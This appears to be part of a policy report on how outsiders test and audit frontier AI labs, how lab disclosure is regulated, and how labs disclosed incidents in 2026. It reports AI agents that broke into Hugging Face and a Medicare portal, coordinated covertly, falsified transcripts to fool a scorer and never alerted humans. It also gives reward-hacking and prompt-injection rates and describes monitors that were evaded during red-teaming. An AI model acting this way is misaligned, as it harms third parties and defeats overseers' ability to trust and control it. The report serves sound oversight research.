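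A company may not always decide alone which findings to publish. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes a public list that Z.ai kept of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai said the list contained only flaws that were already public. The list later disappeared from the company's website, which now says future findings will go through state vulnerability databases.

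When secrecy is justified, STREAM proposes that an independent body see the withheld details and confirm them in the report. The value of this check depends on who the reviewers are, what they are shown, and whether they can publish unfavorable findings.

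## Tests and reviews by outsiders

A third-party evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or reviews a company's safety claims. It usually has less to gain from a good result than the company does, so its findings are more credible. But its access limits what it can find out. Anyone can test a released model, but further access usually requires the developer's permission.

| Access | Who grants it | Who pays | Who can hold back findings | What it can establish |
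|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public models only | Nobody; an account or a download is enough | The tester or its backers | Nobody | How the product behaves as sold |
| Early access before release | The developer | Governments, for their own institutes; often the developer, for private testers | The developer, through confidentiality agreements | Whether a danger shows up while the developer can still act on it |
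| Access with safeguards switched off | The developer | As for early access | As for early access | What the model would do if its filters failed |
| Internal documents and staff | The developer | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | The developer, usually through redactions | Whether the company's reasoning holds up, and how it uses models in-house |

Much of the public information about these arrangements comes from the Future of Life Institute's survey for its Summer 2026 index. Of the five companies that answered, four said they had commissioned outside tests of their best public model before releasing it, and the fifth, Z.ai, said it had not.

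### What anyone can test

In December 2026 Gray Swan, which had tested Astra with OpenAI, launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of AI models on 17 benchmarks. According to the news site iAfrica, the topics covered include prompt injection, ideological bias, manipulative "dark patterns" and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task.

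OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan presumably ran each scenario several times, since one instance in 25 runs would be 4%.

Google did much better on prompt injection. Gray Swan compromised Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time, the lowest rate of any model, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Models with downloadable weights were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones, but the closed models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in about half of cases or more.

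Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, but it also does business with some of the companies it ranks. OpenAI uses it to look for jailbreaks, and it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia still got poor results, which suggests that Gray Swan did not favour it.

A test of a closed public model can't separate the model from its filters, which matters to anyone worried about thieves stealing it.

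### Early access, and who controls the findings

Early access lets outsiders find problems while the company can still delay the release. OpenAI gave early versions and the final candidates of GPT-5.5 to several testers, including the UK's AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, Apollo Research, Irregular and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio. In its survey answer, Anthropic named only AISI, for hacking tests, and referred readers to its system cards and website for the rest.

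The survey asked about "independent" testers, meaning those with no financial or governance ties to the company. Some of the testers that companies listed don't clearly meet that definition. OpenAI said that CAISI, AISI and METR had no financial ties to it, but it did not say the same of Apollo, SecureBio or Irregular. It also gives every tester free use of its models for the work, which it doesn't consider a financial incentive. Google DeepMind said it pays its testers and that the payment never depends on their conclusions. Meta listed Scale AI, a company in which it bought a 49% stake in 2025.

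Payment from a lab doesn't by itself discredit a tester's findings, since companies also pay their own financial auditors. But a tester who wants to be hired for the next model has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee doesn't depend on what it finds.

The companies also have considerable control over what testers publish. OpenAI said that pre-release results fall under a confidentiality agreement or need its approval, and that it has the final say on what its system cards include. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of outside findings and likewise has the final say. Anthropic lets evaluators publish their findings after it has reviewed and possibly redacted them. So a reader who finds a reassuring outside result in a system card can't tell whether the tester also reported something worse.

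Some outsiders have published their findings anyway. OpenAI cites a report in which METR stated that it had not changed its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of OpenAI's review. Readers who can't see what a company removed can at least learn from such a statement whether it mattered. OpenAI says some government findings stay private because the institutes themselves prefer it.

Testers also have little time. Two companies answered the survey's question about the longest continuous access they gave any tester, and both chose "more than two weeks", an option that covers at most three weeks. METR didn't test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity.

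Even a thorough test may not cover the exact model customers get. Google DeepMind disclosed that it made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and didn't mention them in the model card. Small changes probably make little difference, but only the company can judge how small they were.

Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks. A model could sabotage its developer or interfere with its successor while employees are using it, long before customers get it. Apollo points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. In the survey, one company said that outside tests finished before broad use inside the company, and another said they didn't.

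### Access with safeguards switched off

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it gives some testers a "helpful-only" version of its model, which it hasn't trained to refuse, along with the model's visible reasoning if they need it. Google DeepMind switches off the filters relevant to a tester's field. No company reported letting outsiders train a model further or examine its internal activations before release. Both would be stronger forms of access. Further training, for example, can bring out abilities that testers don't find through prompting.

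AISI published a report in August 2026 on 122 runs in which agents had live internet access. According to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication, the institute had deliberately given them this access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious episode, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real people who maintain open-source software. The attempts failed, AISI found no resulting harm, and no model escaped its test environment.

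Even if every action came from a different run, at least 84% of the runs had no such actions. The report is still strong evidence that these models can overstep without anyone asking them to, because some of the targets were real. It is weaker evidence about the products customers use, because those products have the filters on.

GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in AISI's simulation, although it never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's own honeypot test. The set-ups differed, so neither result refutes the other. But someone who had read only OpenAI's result might have thought the company had fixed the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in.

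Outside results can also be hard to interpret. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored tasks on which the model cheated. Counting those tasks as successes rather than failures raises the estimate.

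The highest of the three figures is more than 20 times the lowest, and each is useful for a reasonable question. Someone who wants to give Sol a long job should look at the lowest, because a faked result is useless to them. Someone worried about what Sol could do if it ignored the rules might care more about the other two. METR's independence doesn't help readers choose between the figures, but because METR published all three, readers can see how much depends on the choice.

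### Reviews of a company's reasoning

Outsiders can also review a company's argument that its models are safe. METR has done this for Anthropic several times, starting with *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

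METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published both reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but could have analysed some of it further. METR expected the published report to have the same content as the version it had seen, though perhaps not the same wording. It promised another review if any change affected its opinions.

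Anthropic's February claim about automated research fared worse. METR (2026) again wrote an original and an updated review. The updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took account of changes that Anthropic was planning, but still concluded that the report did not adequately support its "very low" rating. This is probably the clearest case of an outside reviewer contradicting a developer's published argument, and the review required access to nonpublic material.

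In the public version of its next risk report, Anthropic wrote in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It left out its central estimate, which was just under two in the private version that METR read, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible" the true factor was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

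The difference between 1.97 and two matters because a plausible doubling of the overall rate of progress would put a model over Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The public wording suggests that Anthropic is below that threshold, but the private wording suggests that the company can't be sure.

Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but hadn't. SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

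A METR researcher also spent weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, to test the software meant to catch one. According to METR (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort". But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the notes and brainstorming that went into the attack. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion depends on AI agents often having to plan in writing that monitors can read, and Astra already needs less written reasoning than earlier models.

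### Conclusions without the evidence

METR's most extensive review of a single company is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff interviews, data on training and computing power, and results for unreleased models.

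METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The review therefore broadly confirmed Anthropic's claim, with an adjustment that required non-public data.

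METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but was very unsure of that number. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times. That is below Anthropic's threshold, but the uncertainty is easily large enough to include a doubling.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that they were about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

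Readers can't repeat most of this assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely. METR also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for speeding up, which would make the risk worse. This is a better reason than trade secrecy alone, since the danger METR was assessing is fast progress itself. The redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic. METR has far less commercial interest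 in the outcome, so this is an improvement, but only a modest one if METR and Anthropic's researchers are both unsure how to interpret the evidence.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape their developers' control. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text.

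### How much assurance this gives

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for outside audits of AI companies, defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for comparing such checks. An audit at the first level examines particular systems for a limited time. The fourth level is continuous verification meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Higher levels require more access and more of the auditor's time, and they let the auditor rely less on what the company chooses to show.

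Most testing before a release is around the first level at best. A team that has a model for two weeks can learn something about that model, but little about whether the company keeps its promises. METR went well beyond this in its 11 weeks at Anthropic, because it could interview staff and compare their accounts with internal data.

Nothing published so far comes close to the top level of the scale, which is meant to give assurance without relying on a company's honesty. METR depended on Anthropic for its data and would have had trouble noticing a withheld file, though there is no sign that anyone withheld one.

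The proposal also calls for independent, well-governed auditors and discusses alternatives to having the audited company pay. Anthropic is funding its first embedded evaluator itself but says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An embedded evaluator can observe a model during training and talk to the people making it, instead of receiving the model shortly before release.

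Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first partner six days later. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture is a questionable choice for an independent check because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from evaluators arguing that embedded teams shouldn't have other significant business with the lab they assess. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it also earns money by helping clients use AI.

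The two labs then argued with evaluators about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its talks, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms it hadn't worked with before.

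Anthropic had softened its position by 15 October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work with "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its own arrangements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists the terms that the companies and evaluators have described.

| Lab | Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
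|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Six people with office space, company hardware and about the same systems as Anthropic's own risk teams | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic | Accenture's AI business, Faculty | Testing models and safeguards | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
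| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysing the inner workings of models in training | Interpretability researchers on site | Mainly for OpenAI's staff; some findings public |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Intermediate versions of the model, training records and monitoring records | After possible redactions |
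| OpenAI | Transluce, a non-profit research lab | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models | After possible redactions; nothing about internal-only models |

METR's terms at Anthropic look the strongest. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, but Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. METR can also object publicly to a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

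OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot and will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. It will see at least one internal model, but can't publish results about unreleased models, the kind outsiders know least about. Its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

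Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions that Apollo will study, including whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control and whether models have tried this during internal use. According to Apollo's thread on X, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo added that it may say so publicly if OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

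Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage the people with the most to report. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

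In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article carried by Formosa Deportiva. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if employees think talking is risky.

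As of early December 2026, none of the embedded teams seems to have published an assessment. METR's November report on Anthropic comes closest, but McCandlish says the work for it began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. At OpenAI, Transluce's six weeks started only in December, and Apollo's four-month pilot, announced in mid-November, is unlikely to end before March 2027.

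## What incidents revealed that the documents had not

In July 2026, two months before the labs promised to let in embedded evaluators, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the hosting company Hugging Face. An incident like this gives outsiders a rare chance to check what a lab has published, because the victim has records that the lab doesn't control.

The Hugging Face case is the best documented, with accounts from the victim, OpenAI and outside investigators. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also had incidents, and OpenAI had another involving an Australian government portal.

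### What readers could have known beforehand

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, which no OpenAI model had officially reached by July. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so OpenAI would not normally have published a system card for it.

OpenAI's first statement about the incident (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published five weeks later, added that the company had tested and validated the environment beforehand. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. These covered many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the incident happened.

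OpenAI monitors its models' reasoning and Anthropic has bioweapon filters, but neither company had applied its safeguard everywhere. Someone who had heard only that the safeguards existed would not have known about these gaps.

Before the break-in became known, OpenAI had already seen failures that its pre-deployment tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees found them while using a long-running model, and that OpenAI paused access, added monitoring and then restored limited access. OpenAI published the post on 20 July, the same day it found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face.

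### Eight weeks of warnings

The tests used ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark on which OpenAI later based its honeypot test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (26 August 2026) and the accompanying summary show that the company had several chances to notice the problem.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the message board |
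| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
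| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face, which helped confirm the connection |

The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, after the first three warnings. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings contributed to the incident and that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

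Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face had reconstructed events from more than 17,000 logged actions but did not know which model was responsible. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still did not name a culprit.

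OpenAI learned partly by accident that Hugging Face had already revoked the stolen credentials. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, it found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. A victim with poorer records might have taken much longer to connect the attack to OpenAI.

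OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, only a day after making the link, and labelled the findings preliminary. But the statement gave an incomplete picture of how well OpenAI had been monitoring its agents. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which a reader could easily take to mean that the team had caught the attack on Hugging Face. The August report shows that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems.

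The July statement also omitted the earlier warnings, including the compromise OpenAI had found on 5 July. A week later OpenAI added that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It also corrected its description of the main model from "pre-release" to a prototype it had never planned to release.

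In that update, OpenAI said it had deactivated the model. The next day, it shut down another version from the same family that was still running. Outsiders could not have caught this, and OpenAI itself seems to have had some trouble tracking where its research models were in use.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in a test. For models of Astra's class, the rule covers all tool use. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

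According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident, so their success on it is weaker evidence that they would catch the next one. Alerts did go off on 27 June and 5 July, and staff investigated both, so detection wasn't the only problem. The 30-minute rule is probably the more important change, because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure.

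The next major system card, for Astra in September, included the honeypot test, so the incident led OpenAI to publish a test of the behaviour that had caused it. But the card couldn't show whether the new containment worked, and the containment failed during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI disclosed the failure within days.

OpenAI also argues that customers faced much less risk than Hugging Face did, because it had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. In early experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the software and standing instructions from its public products. This is useful evidence about the products, but it is less reassuring about research inside the company, where those safeguards were off and the agents reached other people's systems.

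### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. The two groups' account came out on the same day as OpenAI's own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), theirs was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' access in detail. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data.

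The investigators began with about 285 transcripts (records of an agent's reasoning and actions), which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After return visits, they had about 1,300, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board. To check for missing agents, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

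This check could reveal whether OpenAI had handed over an unrepresentative selection of transcripts, but not whether something was missing from both sets of records, since OpenAI supplied both. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't run the main model. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either.

Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read themselves, so most of the reading was done by AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They spot-checked the results and found a number of errors. They noticed no lies, but say they could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

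### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts attribute most of the attack to the research prototype and describe how agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. Both also give impossible tasks as a major cause. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among them.

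| | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July |
| Early warnings and OpenAI's response | Described | Out of scope |
| Number of agents | No total given | About 1,200 on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack |
| Main reason for attacking Hugging Face | Finding solutions to the test | Finding out how the test was scored |
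| Altered records | No observed attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see | At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries |
| Whether agents tried to alert a human | Not discussed | None did |

The accounts of motive differ partly in emphasis. In its August summary, OpenAI also wrote that many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking because they thought the scoring system would reject it. The investigators had AI agents classify 100 transcripts from the hour when the most agents joined the attack. They classified about 60% of the attacking agents as mainly wanting information about the scoring, and about 30% as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators did not check these classifications closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

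The difference over altered records matters more, because OpenAI's monitors and any later investigation rely mainly on transcripts. The agents falsified parts of some records to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read them. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, in about 7% of the transcripts, but could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI wrote that no attempt had succeeded, though it may have been referring to different logs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, so neither account resolves the conflict.

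From the transcripts, the investigators also found that agents often acknowledged in writing that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical. These doubts rarely stopped them, and more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. The finding corrected an early report by Fortune (2026), which wrote in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

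OpenAI quotes agents that refused to take part, and the investigators also found one that refused. Only the investigators reported that almost no agent considered telling a human. They searched all their transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered it, but none of them did so. This matters to anyone hoping that some agents would report others' misconduct.

### What the investigators could not examine

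OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, covering the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning and cooperation, among other things. OpenAI added one of the seven, about whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's investigation and remedies were adequate.

The outsiders therefore checked the agents' actions much more thoroughly than the company's. The account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI. It is fairly credible because it is unflattering, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that it is complete.

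OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The investigators could not test this claim because looking for a wider pattern was also out of scope. OpenAI's own analysis gives some reason to doubt it. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over time, although the full combination may be rare.

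OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from the general terms of their work. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report still criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has in American plane crash investigations, required by law if necessary.

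The comparison with air crash investigations sets a high standard, since those investigators don't need the airline's permission to ask whether it ignored a warning. But it does show the main weakness of this arrangement, which is that OpenAI chose which parts of its conduct would be open to question.

### Anthropic, Meta, Google and Medicare

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, which dated back to April. At least three months passed between the earliest test and the disclosure. Anthropic may not have known about the break-ins for all of that time, because a company that misconfigures a test may not notice what the model did until it reviews the test.

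Misconfiguration is a more ordinary explanation than OpenAI's, and in some ways more worrying, because a lab can describe a test accurately in a system card, with the right number of questions and a sensible pass mark, without knowing that the model has access to real systems. The STREAM criteria described earlier would not necessarily reveal the mistake.

The cases at Meta and Google are linked to Irregular, which also tested Astra for OpenAI. When a lab hires an outside tester, containment can depend on the tester's systems as well as the lab's own. That adds another place where a model can get out, and readers may learn little about it from the lab's safety framework.

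The longest known delay in telling a victim involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's agents gained access to a Medicare portal in June. OpenAI knew of this by some point in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. That was at least ten weeks after the agents gained access.

OpenAI's 37-page technical report of 26 August is about Hugging Face and doesn't mention the intrusion into the Medicare portal, a government service. OpenAI may not have known about that intrusion when it finished the report.

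OpenAI took one day to publicly disclose the Hugging Face incident and much longer to inform the Australian government. It may have needed more time to work out what had happened in the second case, but Hugging Face had also already announced its break-in, so OpenAI could not have kept that incident quiet for long. OpenAI's survey answers showed that it has no written notification rule of its own, so the company decides when it knows enough to tell the people affected, unless a law sets a deadline.

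### Why the number of incidents is a poor score

The Hugging Face and Anthropic cases began in test environments, which few ratings assess. A lab could rate well for its written promises and product safeguards and still run its most dangerous tests on a badly isolated network.

Nobody outside the labs knows how many incidents went unreported or how many tests each lab ran, so a lab's incident total would be an unreliable score. The number of runs is known for AISI's live-internet tests, but the labs generally don't disclose it for their own.

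The known cases appear to be a small share of the total. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants labs to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. Shared logs would make a count more meaningful if the labs defined incidents the same way.

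A bare count of incidents mostly favors labs that disclose little. Critics of OpenAI drew much of their material from its own report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and the security news site CyberScoop both led with early warnings that OpenAI had itself disclosed. A lab that kept poor logs, or never looked for break-ins, would have had nothing to publish and would have avoided such headlines.

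Ratings would do better to score who found the incident and how quickly the lab told the people affected. It is harder for a lab to improve those scores by saying nothing, because the victim may eventually publish its own account. These measures would also distinguish cases that a simple count treats as equal. OpenAI would get some credit for acting quickly in July once it had made the connection, but less credit because it learned of the attack after the victim did and took weeks to notify Australia.

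## What the law now makes labs disclose, and to whom

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first US state law specifically on the catastrophic risks of frontier AI, has required labs since January 2026 to publish safety documents and report certain incidents to the state. However, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI break-in.

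The law's definitions explain why. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
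- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Breaking into another company's servers doesn't count on its own. The fourth kind comes closest, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified records, but they did so to fool an automated scorer.

Amendments to the bill narrowed some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53 and a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Pho's outlet that the narrower approach was a mistake.

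### Four sets of rules

New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy much of California's text. The table follows the wording of California's SB 53, New York's *S. 8828* (which amended the state's RAISE Act), and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties, and companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply.

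| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| What the company writes | Safety framework; report with each release; summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Same as California | Same, plus a yearly audit by an outsider | Safety framework; report on each model; incident reports |
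| What the public sees | Framework and release reports, with redactions | Same as California | Same, plus the redacted audit | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Who receives the confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
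| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Depends on severity |
| Compulsory outside check | None | None | Independent audit | None in the Act; the Code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

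All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of such models must still publish basic release information and report incidents, but the main penalty clauses mention only the large developers.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of laws and voluntary codes, found that the EU's rules cover more models than any current US state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

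The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and the biggest labs earn many times that. California's bill originally set a maximum of $10 million. New York's maximum fines also fell by 90%. They were originally $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The limits apply to each violation, so a company could still face several fines at once.

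### What the public gets

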